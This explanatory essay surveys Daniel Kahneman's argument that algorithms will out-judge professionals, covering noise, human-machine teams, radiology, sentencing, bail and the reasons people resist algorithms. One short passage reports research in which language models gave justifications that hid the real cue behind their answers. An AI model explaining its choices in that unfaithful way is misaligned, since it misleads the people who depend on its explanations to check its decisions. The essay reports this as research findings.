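# Daniel Kahneman on AI, jobs and how people will adjust to machines that judge better

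## Why Kahneman expected machines to judge better than people

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was an Israeli-American psychologist who studied how people make judgments and decisions, and how they go wrong. He did much of his best-known work with the psychologist Amos Tversky. In his introduction to Hidden Brain's *The Transformative Ideas of Daniel Kahneman*, Shankar Vedantam credited the two with weakening economists' basic assumption that people are rational. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and reached a wide audience with *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His last book, *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, was about a kind of error he admitted he had neglected for most of his career.

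In those later years he also told several interviewers that algorithms would come to judge better than people, and that society would find it hard to adjust. An algorithm here means any fixed rule that turns information into a judgment, from a simple formula to a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most of these remarks were short spoken answers to questions about something else.

| Date | Interviewer | Subject |
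|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | None (conference remarks) | Whether AI has limits |
| April 2018 | Erik Brynjolfsson | Human and algorithmic error |
| November 2018 | Tyler Cowen | Noise, overriding machines, common sense |
| 2020 | Lex Fridman | What deep learning lacks |
| May 2021 | The Observer | *Noise* and adjusting to AI |
| September 2021 | Spencer Greenberg | Error, rules and the limits of prediction |
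| October 2021 | Paul Thies, for Jacobs | Noise and trust in algorithms |
| Spring 2022 | Sara Frueh, for Issues in Science and Technology | Noise in institutions |
| April 2023 | Joseph Walker | Working with Tversky, rationality, AI |

### Bias, noise and the error formula

Kahneman's expectation came more from his view of human judgment than from anything particular to computers. He treated a judgment as a measurement made by a human mind. A doctor making a diagnosis or an underwriter pricing an insurance policy places a case on a scale, and can err in the same two ways as any measuring instrument.

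In an interview for Jacobs' podcast, transcribed as *Sound Judgment Turn Down the Noise* (2022), Kahneman used a bathroom scale to explain the difference between bias and noise. A scale that reads too low on average is biased. If it shows a different number each time the same person steps on it, it is noisy, even if the readings average out to the true weight. Averaging ten readings reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

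Noise among professionals has several sources. Some physicians find heart problems more often than their colleagues do in identical electrocardiograms. Two people interviewing the same job candidate may care about different things, one about originality and the other about reliability. And a single physician may prescribe antibiotics more readily in the afternoon, when tired, than in the morning. Kahneman went through such cases with Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), and held that most noise comes from the way individuals respond differently to particular cases, more than from general severity or passing mood. He also gave Greenberg the formula on which the whole argument turns, and which he traced to the mathematician Gauss:

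total squared error = bias² + noise²

The left side is the average of the squared errors. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical distance from that average. Suppose two forecasters predict the same quantity, and one guesses 1 too low while the other guesses 7 too high. The bias, their average error, is 3. Each error is 4 away from that average, so the noise is 4. The squared errors are 1 and 49, and their average is 25, or 9 + 16. If both forecasters had instead guessed 3 too high, the bias would still be 3, but the noise would be zero and the average squared error would be 9.

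Kahneman told Jacobs that halving the noise improves accuracy as much as halving the bias, but this is true only when the two start out equal. In the example, halving the noise reduces the error from 25 to 13, while halving the bias reduces it only to 18.25. In general, reducing noise reduces error as long as the bias doesn't change, even if an organisation doesn't know what its bias is.

Noise is also easier to measure than bias. Someone looking at the back of a shooting target can see how scattered the holes are, but can't see bias without knowing where the bullseye is. Likewise, an organisation can measure noise by giving many employees the same case and comparing their answers, without knowing the right one.

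Machines enter the argument at this point. "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output," Kahneman said of algorithms in the conversation with Brynjolfsson that MIT Sloan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?* reports. A crude rule with a bias of 4 and no noise has a squared error of 16, and so beats the two forecasters, although its bias is worse than theirs. (Large language models are a partial exception. They usually choose their words with some randomness, and can answer the same question differently on two occasions.)

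The rule can be very crude. Collins's blog post *Noise*, written while the book was in preparation, summarises a method that Kahneman and three colleagues published in *Harvard Business Review*. To rank loan applications, a lender picks six to eight variables obviously related to repayment, such as assets and debts. For each applicant, the lender calculates how many standard deviations each variable is from the average of past applications, and flips the sign for variables such as debts. The mean of those numbers is the applicant's score. The lender doesn't have to fit the formula to data on who repaid, and the formula gives the same applicant the same score every time.

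### The insurance noise audit

How much this matters depends on how noisy professionals are, and Kahneman's favourite evidence came from an insurance company he was advising in the mid-2010s. Executives there wrote realistic cases like those their specialists routinely handled. The cases involved expensive risks, such as financial firms wanting cover against fraud, as he told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). There were six cases and 50 underwriters, according to MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018), and each underwriter put a dollar premium on the cases.

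To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one sets a premium of $7,500 and the other $12,500, the difference is $5,000 and the average is $10,000, so the two differ by 50%. Repeating this for every pair shows how far apart two underwriters picked at random are likely to be. Chance decides which underwriter handles a customer's file, so the customer's premium depends partly on chance.

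Before seeing the results, the executives mostly expected a difference of about 10%. Kahneman gave the audit's finding as 50% to Cowen, 52% to Greenberg and 56% to Brynjolfsson. The book's figure is the one to use. In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in a review for Econlib, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put the median difference in underwriting at 55%. They add that 828 senior executives from various industries, asked what they would expect in a case like this, also gave a median answer of 10%. The figures for the company's claims adjusters also differ. Kahneman told Cowen 58%, whereas strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the book's figure as 43%.

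None of these discrepancies changes the main finding, that the noise was several times what the people in charge imagined. But the wording in MIT IDE's edited highlights, that the underwriters "disagreed about 56% of the time", is misleading, because 56% is the size of a typical gap between them, not how often they disagreed.

Kahneman drew a harsher conclusion from the audit than it supports. He told Cowen that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk, but a 55% gap between underwriters on the same case does not show that. If the right premiums for different clients range from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, underwriters who differ by half may still sort the safe clients from the risky ones well. The audit also had no correct premiums to compare theirs with, and it did not test an algorithm. It shows that one company's underwriting was very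 noisy, but not how much better a machine would have priced the risks.

### A model that beats the clinician it copies

More direct evidence comes from an older result in psychology. A clinician looks at the same set of measurements for a large number of patients and predicts how each will turn out. A researcher then fits a simple equation to the clinician's predictions, without using any data on what happened to the patients. Yet the equation tends to predict the patients' outcomes better than the clinician does. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, gave the classic account in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He set out the conditions under which such a model will be the more valid predictor and asked whether real clinical decisions meet them.

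Kahneman's explanation was noise. A clinician has a habitual way of weighing the measurements but departs from it at random from one patient to the next, because of fatigue, mood or whatever came to mind first. The equation reproduces the clinician's usual weighting without this random variation.

If the clinician's departures from the equation are pure noise, the clinician's correlation with outcomes equals the equation's correlation with outcomes multiplied by the correlation between equation and clinician. For example, if the equation correlates 0.40 with outcomes and 0.80 with the clinician's judgments, the clinician will correlate 0.32 with outcomes. The equation predicts better, but only modestly, because it reproduces any flaws in the clinician's policy.

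The model's advantage depends on that "if". Kahneman told Greenberg that the model could be better for only one reason, and he was probably right about the main reason in cases where it does win. But sometimes a clinician departs from the usual policy because of something real that the equation has no term for. Removing those departures makes the judgments less accurate, which is why Goldberg had to specify conditions.

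The wider literature compares people with simple rules of every sort, not only with models of themselves. Kahneman summarized some 70 years of it by saying that the rules do about as well as people in roughly half the comparisons and better in the other half, though "never by very much". He thought machine learning did better than these older methods wherever there was enough data. The small margin is in tension with his 2017 advice to replace people with algorithms "whenever possible", published as Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. Hardly anyone would notice a small gain in accuracy in a single case, but it can still be worth having over millions of cases, particularly when a formula costs less than an expert.

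### What nobody can predict

The margin is small partly because events are hard to predict, whoever or whatever is judging. Kahneman illustrated this to Greenberg with the Fragile Families study, a large dataset on children, many of them from broken homes. As he described it, researchers had thousands of items of information on each child, covering health, development and family history back to the grandparents. About 160 experts competed to predict events in the children's lives, such as whether the family would be evicted in a particular year. He said the best entry was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

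He took that result to be the limit of predictability for both people and algorithms. Greenberg wondered whether other information might push the number up. The objection is fair, because such a contest shows only the limit for the data the contestants had. Kahneman replied that most of the missing information does not exist yet when the prediction is due, such as whom the child will go out with today and whether that crowd will turn out to be good or bad. He said much the same about hiring, where success depends on future colleagues and on how the first weeks go.

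This kind of unpredictability adds a third term to the error formula that no judge can reduce. If chance events contribute 100 to the squared error in the earlier example, the total is 125. Removing all the noise lowers it to 109, an improvement of 13%, compared with 64% when chance played no part. The case for the machine is therefore strongest where the available information largely determines the answer, as it does in chess and may do in a medical scan, and weakest for forecasts of how a person's life will go.

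### No fixed limits, and some doubts

Kahneman also claimed that machines can eventually do everything people do, though none of this implies it. He made the claim in September 2017, at a conference on the economics of AI. He was there to comment on a paper by the economist Colin Camerer, but spent much of his time on whether AI would replace people, according to Digitopoly's post on the conference, *Kahneman on AI versus Humans*.

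Kahneman said, "I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do." He described the brain as a very efficient, very noisy computer made of meat and said "there is no magic there". If AI had enough data, he found it hard to imagine a task that would stay reserved for humans. He thought the limitations people saw were due to the field's youth, since deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had taken off only about eight years before. He asked the audience to picture it in fifty years. The speed of progress also struck him. People had expected AI to need ten years to win at the board game Go, but it had needed a small fraction of that.

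This argument about what is possible in principle is hard to fault if one accepts that the brain is a kind of computer. But it includes no date and no reason to think that the methods of 2017 would be enough.

Some speakers had wanted to leave it to humans to decide how good or bad an outcome is, but Kahneman saw no reason for that either. He argued that a program that watched a person's choices would make better choices for that person, because it would be free of noise. This applies the argument for the model of the clinician to preferences instead of predictions, and it is less convincing there. A patient's outcome shows whether the clinician or the equation was right, but there is no comparable check on what a person really prefers, so a change of mind can look just like noise in a record of past choices. Kahneman even expected robots to be wiser than people, since he took wisdom to be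 breadth of view. He also expected them to be welcome company for the old.

He was more guarded about the AI of his own day. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had popularized the distinction between System 1, the fast, effortless thinking that answers 2 + 2, and System 2, the slow, effortful thinking that 17 × 24 requires. In January 2017 he told Leaf (2017), in *Brainstorm Health Daily*, that the new AI was System 1, and that this was remarkable because logic is much easier to program than intuition. In November 2018 he told Cowen that perception had become manageable and "thinking is difficult again". He wanted to know when a machine could simulate common sense, and whether it understood what it was talking about. He thought nobody would claim that for even the most sophisticated programs.

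Kahneman discussed the limits of deep learning most fully in 2020, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman*. He said that deep learning could match patterns and anticipate what comes next, but could not reason or represent causes or meaning. Until someone solved that, he said, its achievements would be marvellous but limited. Translation programs worked very well without understanding what they translated, and he suspected that real understanding would require perception and contact with the world. He also agreed with the psychologist Gary Marcus that a child learns from two or three examples, while a machine needs a vast number.

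These doubts are consistent with his 2017 claim, which was about what AI could do eventually. He also thought a machine could sometimes win without understanding. He told Fridman that in chess and Go there is a lot of anticipation and "zero understanding". But he grew warier of predicting when any of this would change. In *Daniel Kahneman* (Walker, 2023), he quoted a Hebrew saying that prophecy was given to fools, and said that forecasting AI's development made very little sense.

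Kahneman's doubts about whether deep learning could reason are out of date. In 2026, AI systems built on it solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their proofs were long chains of argument, many of which proof-checking software could verify line by line. Those results are much weaker evidence against his other doubts, because a system can produce a correct proof without perceiving the physical world or understanding cause and effect in it.

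## Whether professionals will be replaced or will work with machines

Kahneman thought that teams of professionals and machines, such as a doctor checking a machine's diagnosis, would be a passing phase. Many people who accept that machines will beat professionals at particular judgments still expect the professionals to keep their place. In 2018, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Kahneman whether AI could take over a very large number of jobs or whether people would always have to work with the machines. "That we will need human beings is, I think, an illusion," Kahneman answered.

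### Why he expected the teams to break up

His argument began with how machines learn. A doctor learns mainly from her own patients, but every copy of a program can learn from what any other copy encounters. He told Jacobs that all the self-driving cars on the road "are as one car in terms of what they learn". In Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022), he gave faster learning as the reason AI would soon be better than people. A doctor who sees 5,000 cases a year sees 150,000 in a 30-year career, while a program installed in 1,000 hospitals with 5,000 cases a year each could learn from 5 million in its first year.

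If a person and a machine start out about equally good and the machine improves faster, they won't stay equal for long. Kahneman told Walker in 2023 that this made collaboration between a diagnostician and an AI diagnostic tool "very unstable". Once the machine is ahead, the person has less and less to add. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he had said that once a machine was advanced enough to be of real help, the person it was helping might become "superfluous within a fairly short time".

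He allowed for one exception, a problem that people can solve and the machine can't. But the machine would have to recognise such a problem and call someone, which he thought would be very hard to program if the machine didn't understand the problem.

The argument from pooled experience applies better to self-driving cars than to medical diagnosis. A car's misjudgment of a gap in traffic is apparent within seconds, but a hospital may need years to discover that a scan it passed as clear had shown an early cancer. Someone also has to connect the two records and retrain the program before any copy of it improves. Kahneman set a similar condition for replacing people. He thought AI was not yet ready for many domains, according to Newell (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman on the Problem Thornier Than Cognitive Bias*, but that human judges could become superfluous wherever problems could be structured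 in regular ways and enough data collected about them.

His standard example was chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion, and afterwards promoted contests in which players could consult programs. For some years a grandmaster with a program was stronger than either alone. By 2018, Kahneman told Cowen, the programs no longer needed the grandmasters. Collins (2018) noticed the same thing in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, and called Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson's account of these teams "somewhat optimistic".

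Chess supports his claim about the teams, but it is an unusually easy case for a machine. The rules are fixed, nobody disputes the result, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Kahneman acknowledged to Fridman that Go, though endlessly complicated, was "very constrained", and that the real world held many more surprises. Grandmasters also still earn a living because the public pays to watch people play, a source of income that dermatologists don't have.

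Dermatology was his other example for Cowen. He said that programs already diagnosed better than people, and that a person allowed to intervene would introduce more mistakes than she corrected. This went beyond the evidence of the time. In the best-known study, Esteva and colleagues (2017) tested a program on photographs of skin lesions and found it about as accurate as 21 dermatologists, but they did not show that it could run a clinic. On essay grading, he only conjectured that a program would easily do better than "hurried and tired professors".

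### Who should have the last word

When people and programs work together and disagree, Kahneman thought the program should decide. "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word," he said in the 2018 conversation that MIT Sloan reports. He observed that most of us take it as obvious that the person should have the last word.

He explained the rule with the example of a bank loan. An algorithm approves an applicant, and the banker then reads in the newspaper that police have arrested the applicant for fraud. She should refuse the loan, because she has decisive information that the algorithm lacks. If she merely has a feeling that the applicant is unreliable, she should let the approval stand. The arrest has to be news, because a bank can put old arrests into its data and let the algorithm weigh them. MIT Sloan's summary loses this detail by placing the arrest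 "in the past".

Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, after an example of Paul Meehl's from the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but it is no use if he broke his leg this morning. People think they see such exceptions too often, however. Kahneman told Cowen that in many experiments, people who overrode formulas generally did worse than if they had left them alone.

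Suppose an algorithm gets a yes-or-no decision right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the algorithm will be right in 18% of cases and only the person in 8%, so they will disagree in 26%. If the person's decision is used whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If she could override the algorithm only when she was right, accuracy would rise to 98%. Overriding improves accuracy when more than half of the overrides are correct. Kahneman thought people mostly couldn't tell which of their disagreements with the algorithm were well founded, and that they overrode it far too often.

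People still have more to do under the rule than the word "superfluous" suggests. Kahneman said in the same conversation that a person can supply impressions that a machine cannot gather, but is bad at combining them. For example, an interviewer could rate a job candidate's reliability and let a formula combine that rating with the test scores.

### Cheap prediction and human evaluation

Some economists expect better machines to make people's contribution more valuable, the opposite of what Kahneman expected. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb start from the observation that machine learning makes predictions inexpensive to produce. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. But a bank that can't be sure also has to weigh the loss from turning away an honest customer against the loss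 from paying a thief, and they call this weighing "judgment". Kahneman counted predictions as judgments too, so his word for the weighing, "evaluation", is less confusing.

Their central result is that prediction and evaluation are usually complements, meaning that having one makes the other worth more. A small example with the structure of their model shows why. A doctor can give a safe treatment worth 6, or a risky one worth either 10 or 0. The patient has one of two equally likely conditions. The doctor hasn't yet worked out what the risky treatment would do in either of them, and thinks that in each, independently, there is a 50% chance that it is worth 10. These are the average results she can expect:

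| | Doesn't know which condition | Knows which condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hasn't evaluated the risky treatment | 6 | 6 |
| Has evaluated the risky treatment | 7 | 8 |

If the doctor neither tests the patient nor evaluates the risky treatment, that treatment is worth 5 on average, so she chooses the safe one. Testing alone doesn't help, because she learns which condition the patient has but not what the treatment would do. If she only evaluates the treatment, a quarter of the time she finds that it is worth 10 in both conditions, and she uses it then. If she does both, she can use it whenever it suits the patient's condition, which is half the time. The test is therefore worth 1 if she has evaluated the treatment and nothing if she hasn't. It also raises the value of evaluating from 1 to 2.

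Proponents of this result say it holds only if evaluation is not too difficult. They also describe a related version, in Gans's slides for the Technology Policy Institute (2017), in which better prediction raises the value of people who spot hidden costs but lowers that of people who spot hidden opportunities.

A larger limit is the assumption that only people can evaluate. Agrawal and colleagues defended it by arguing that no AI could yet work out a person's preferences, except through crude experiments in closed settings. They presented their work at the 2017 conference where Kahneman spoke. He replied to this view, without naming them, by claiming that a program could learn a person's preferences from past choices. Later developments support him on this point. Companies now routinely train language models on people's ratings of rival answers, which is an imperfect way of learning evaluations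 from choices.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines will take the most common cases, for which somebody has already worked out the best action, and the rarest, for which everyone uses a default. People will handle the cases in between. Better prediction at first gives people more of these cases, because it identifies situations that used to go unnoticed. But they add that a firm may then study how its people handle such cases and program a machine to do the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether new work for people appears faster than machines learn the old work. Kahneman expected machines to learn faster, but the model can't predict whether they will.

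It also doesn't guarantee that any particular profession will do the evaluating. In their radiology example, a program reports a 66.6% chance that a mass in the liver is benign. Someone still has to decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile, but that could be the patient's treating physician rather than the radiologist.

The economist David Autor thinks this could be good news for workers with less training. He argued in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let many more people do expert work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. His example was the American nurse practitioner, who diagnoses and prescribes with far less schooling than a doctor. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found some supporting evidence in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. With an AI tool that suggested replies, agents solved 15% more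 problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most.

Kahneman could have accepted all of that study's figures. The tool had learned from the conversations of the company's own agents, and in his account machines help people for a period before replacing them. It is also hard to separate AI that extends skills from AI that replaces them. A tool that lets a nurse make a diagnosis extends the nurse's skills and automates part of the doctor's job. According to empiricrafting's *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agrees with criticism of the slogan "augmentation good, automation bad".

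### Experiments on human–machine teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of such teams. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

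On average, the teams of people and AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The teams fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better than the people, but beat the people by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

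This is close to what Kahneman's rule for the last word would predict. When people were worse than the machine, the team did worse than the machine alone, presumably because the people couldn't tell its mistakes from their own. The bird experiment also fits his account of chess, in which the team was best for a period. The experiments can't show how long that period lasts, since each compares people with one program at one time. Teams also tended to lose on decision tasks and did better at creating things such as text and images, although far fewer experiments tested creative tasks. The search for studies ended in mid-2023, so the programs were much weaker than today's.

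### Radiology

Radiology has been the favourite test case since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was no longer worth training radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, gives his reasoning some support. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists taking part, yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case either to the program or to a radiologist than to have the radiologist decide with the program's help.

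A large Swedish trial of breast screening divided the work differently, with much better results. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this method or to one in which a program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the program's marks. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the usual one. It needed 44% fewer readings and caused hardly any more false alarms.

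In this trial the program's risk score determined how many people looked at each mammogram, and the radiologists made the final decision about whom to recall. In a modest way, the score did what Kahneman had thought so difficult, by directing more human attention to the cases that seemed to need it. We can't tell from the trial whether the radiologists were still necessary, because it had no group in which the program read the mammograms alone.

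American radiologists have prospered. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay was about $520,000, or about 48% more than in 2015. Reading images takes up only part of a radiologist's day, and when reading becomes quicker, hospitals may order more scans. Regulators and insurers have also been slow to accept a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. Hinton's advice would have been bad for a student in 2016. Kahneman was more careful about dates. He told Jacobs in 2021 that many people, including physicians, would have to live with AI that was better than them "within the next couple of decades", and most of that period is still ahead.

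### Jobs and inequality

Although Kahneman thought professionals superfluous, he said almost nothing in his published interviews on AI about wages, inequality or what governments should do for people who lose their work. When Cowen asked him about jobs, he talked about whether people or machines judge better. He told Newell that AI would "produce major problems for humanity in the next few decades", which is too broad to show whether he had unemployment in mind. He called himself "quite worried" at a conference on managing staff, but the worry described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Brings Out the Worst and the Best in Us* was about power within organisations.

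It is easy to credit Kahneman with stronger predictions than he made. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that AI may create a "useless class" of people whom nobody has any economic reason to employ, and in 2021 he and Kahneman held a public conversation with the journalist Kara Swisher. The summary in getAbstract's *Daniel Kahneman and Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation* doesn't separate the two men's points, so it doesn't show that Kahneman shared Harari's view. The claim that a machine can do without a person's judgment is also much narrower than the claim that the economy can do without the person, because the machine may do only one of the twenty tasks in the person's job, and the person may find other work.

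The employment figures for 2026 show no general collapse but give some cause for concern about the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that since late 2022 French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, though total headcount has not visibly fallen.

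One reading is that AI does the routine work that firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff still have knowledge that it lacks. If so, the professions could shrink because firms hire fewer beginners, without anyone being dismissed. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for all beginners would produce much the same decline in the exposed jobs, even without AI.

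## Why people resist algorithms that outperform them

Kahneman wanted the program to make the final decision once it was more accurate than the person, but he knew that most people would object. Over the years he gave several explanations for this resistance but never combined them into a theory. Better technology could remove some of the causes he described, but would not change others.

### Kahneman's explanations

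Kahneman's most general explanation was that people prefer natural things to artificial ones. In *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he called the dislike of algorithms a special case of this preference. He said that, other things being equal, all of us would rather have a human make a diagnosis or pass a sentence. He compared this to how people feel about vaccines. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about an imaginary vaccine that could itself kill a child, and many were reluctant to give it even when the disease was much more likely to kill. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a parent who refuses a vaccine can feel that she has done nothing, whereas in a courtroom somebody or something has to pass sentence.

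People also forgive machines less. In Sydney Business Insights' *Should we let algorithms make decisions for us?*, Kahneman said that a death caused by a self-driving car shocks us much more than one caused by a driver. He thought systems should be judged only by their statistics, but machines also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and these can look foolish or "almost evil". Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10 of 1,000 patients and a program misdiagnoses 5, including 3 of the doctor's 10. The program saves 7 patients from a mistake and harms 2 whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. Those 2 have an obvious grievance, while the 7 may never learn that the program helped them.

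Another difficulty is that a program may be unable to give its reasons. Kahneman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that programs were clearly better than judges at predicting parole violations, but that people didn't want to trust them because they couldn't explain their reasoning. He doubted that people could explain theirs either. He said that when someone asks us why we believe something, reasons come to mind, but in most cases they are a story that has little to do with the real cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why.

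Kahneman concluded that an AI's explanation mainly has to be acceptable to people, though he added that it needs some elements of truth for them to keep accepting it. He may be right about what reassures people, but a prisoner refused parole needs to know whether there is a mistake in the file, and a convincing story could make it harder to find. Language models have made this a practical problem because they produce fluent explanations of their own answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

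Experts in particular resist algorithms because they don't see how much they disagree with one another. Kahneman joked on Conversations with Tyler that it is hard to imagine other people holding a different opinion "when your opinion is right, which it is". He told Issues in Science and Technology that experience makes people more confident even if they never find out whether they were right. An underwriter sees a case like an earlier one, feels inclined to decide it the same way, and takes this consistency as a sign of skill.

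Status is another reason for resistance. Kahneman and Tversky once expected decision analysis, a formal method for choosing between options, to be adopted everywhere. Hardly anyone practises it now, and Kahneman thought this was because leaders hated having analysts second-guess them.

### Judges and sentencing guidelines

Kahneman found noise most shocking in the courts. His main evidence was the study *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). In late 1979 interviewers asked 264 American federal judges to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. All were bank robbers or fraudsters, described by seven facts such as age, criminal record and the amount of money involved. The 208 judges included in the analysis gave an average prison term of seven years. Kahneman told Clearer Thinking that two judges picked at random would differ by about four years.

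The researchers also worked out where the variation in sentences came from:

| Source of variation | Whether to imprison | Length of prison term | Length of supervision | Size of fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the case | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Overall differences between judges | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

An interaction arises, for example, when one judge is especially hard on fraud and another on robbery. For prison terms, about 23 of the 34 percentage points came from judges reacting differently to the same feature of a case. Adding the 21 points for judges' overall severity gives 44, so the choice of judge mattered almost as much as the facts of the crime.

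The cases were artificial, and real judges know more than seven facts about a defendant, so Clancy and colleagues treated their figures as a rough indication of disagreement in real courts. They also didn't test whether the same judge would give the same sentence twice, and any inconsistency there would have added to the noise. An earlier study, in 1974, used reports based largely on real cases and found similar disagreement. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the harshest and mildest sentences for one of those cases were more than 17 years apart.

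Congress responded with a 1984 law that led to binding sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm for judges. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, in *United States v. Booker*. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, matched almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled since the change. A later Sentencing Commission study found that these differences had grown in 25 of 30 cities, according to *If You're Unlucky or Black* in Criminal Legal News.

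Kahneman said judges were much happier without the guidelines. In a 2010 survey cited by Baron-Evans, a lawyer for the federal public defenders, three quarters of district judges preferred the advisory system, and only 3% wanted the old mandatory one back. Kahneman traced this preference to a tradition in which justice is whatever an experienced and upright judge decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. As with bank loans, he would have let judges depart from a rule for a decisive fact, but not for an accumulation of small details.

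Judges also had a good reason to dislike the guidelines, because a rule can remove noise and still be badly biased. For years the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and applying that ratio consistently didn't make it just. Not all differences between judges are errors, either. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* argues that similar cases should get similar sentences, but that no set of rules can replace judgment of the individual case. Taking discretion from judges may also give more of it to prosecutors. Yang found signs that prosecutors decided whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences based on which judge had the case.

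### The bail study

Kahneman's argument was stronger for bail decisions, where a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. He told Jacobs there was compelling evidence that an algorithm would make this prediction better. The best-known study is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who trained a program on records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

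Their main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers solved this by relying on two facts: courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 out of a similar 100. The program picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the later behaviour of those 90 is on record, the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

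In a simulation based on this approach, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but the researchers also found gains for violent crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%. A model that predicted the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, consistent with Goldberg's work on clinicians, so whatever else the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have misled them more than it helped.

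However, a simulation assumes that judges follow the program. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. If Kahneman was right about judges, the gain from a better algorithm depends at least as much on whether they follow it as on its accuracy.

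### Driverless cars

Kahneman told the Observer in 2021 that it would not be enough for driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. He thought the public would demand that they be safer by an enormous margin.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, now provides a test. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are the company's own calculations, though they are based on crashes it must report to the government. The cars have driven too few miles in this study to tell whether they prevent deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would be expected to have less than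 one death over that distance.

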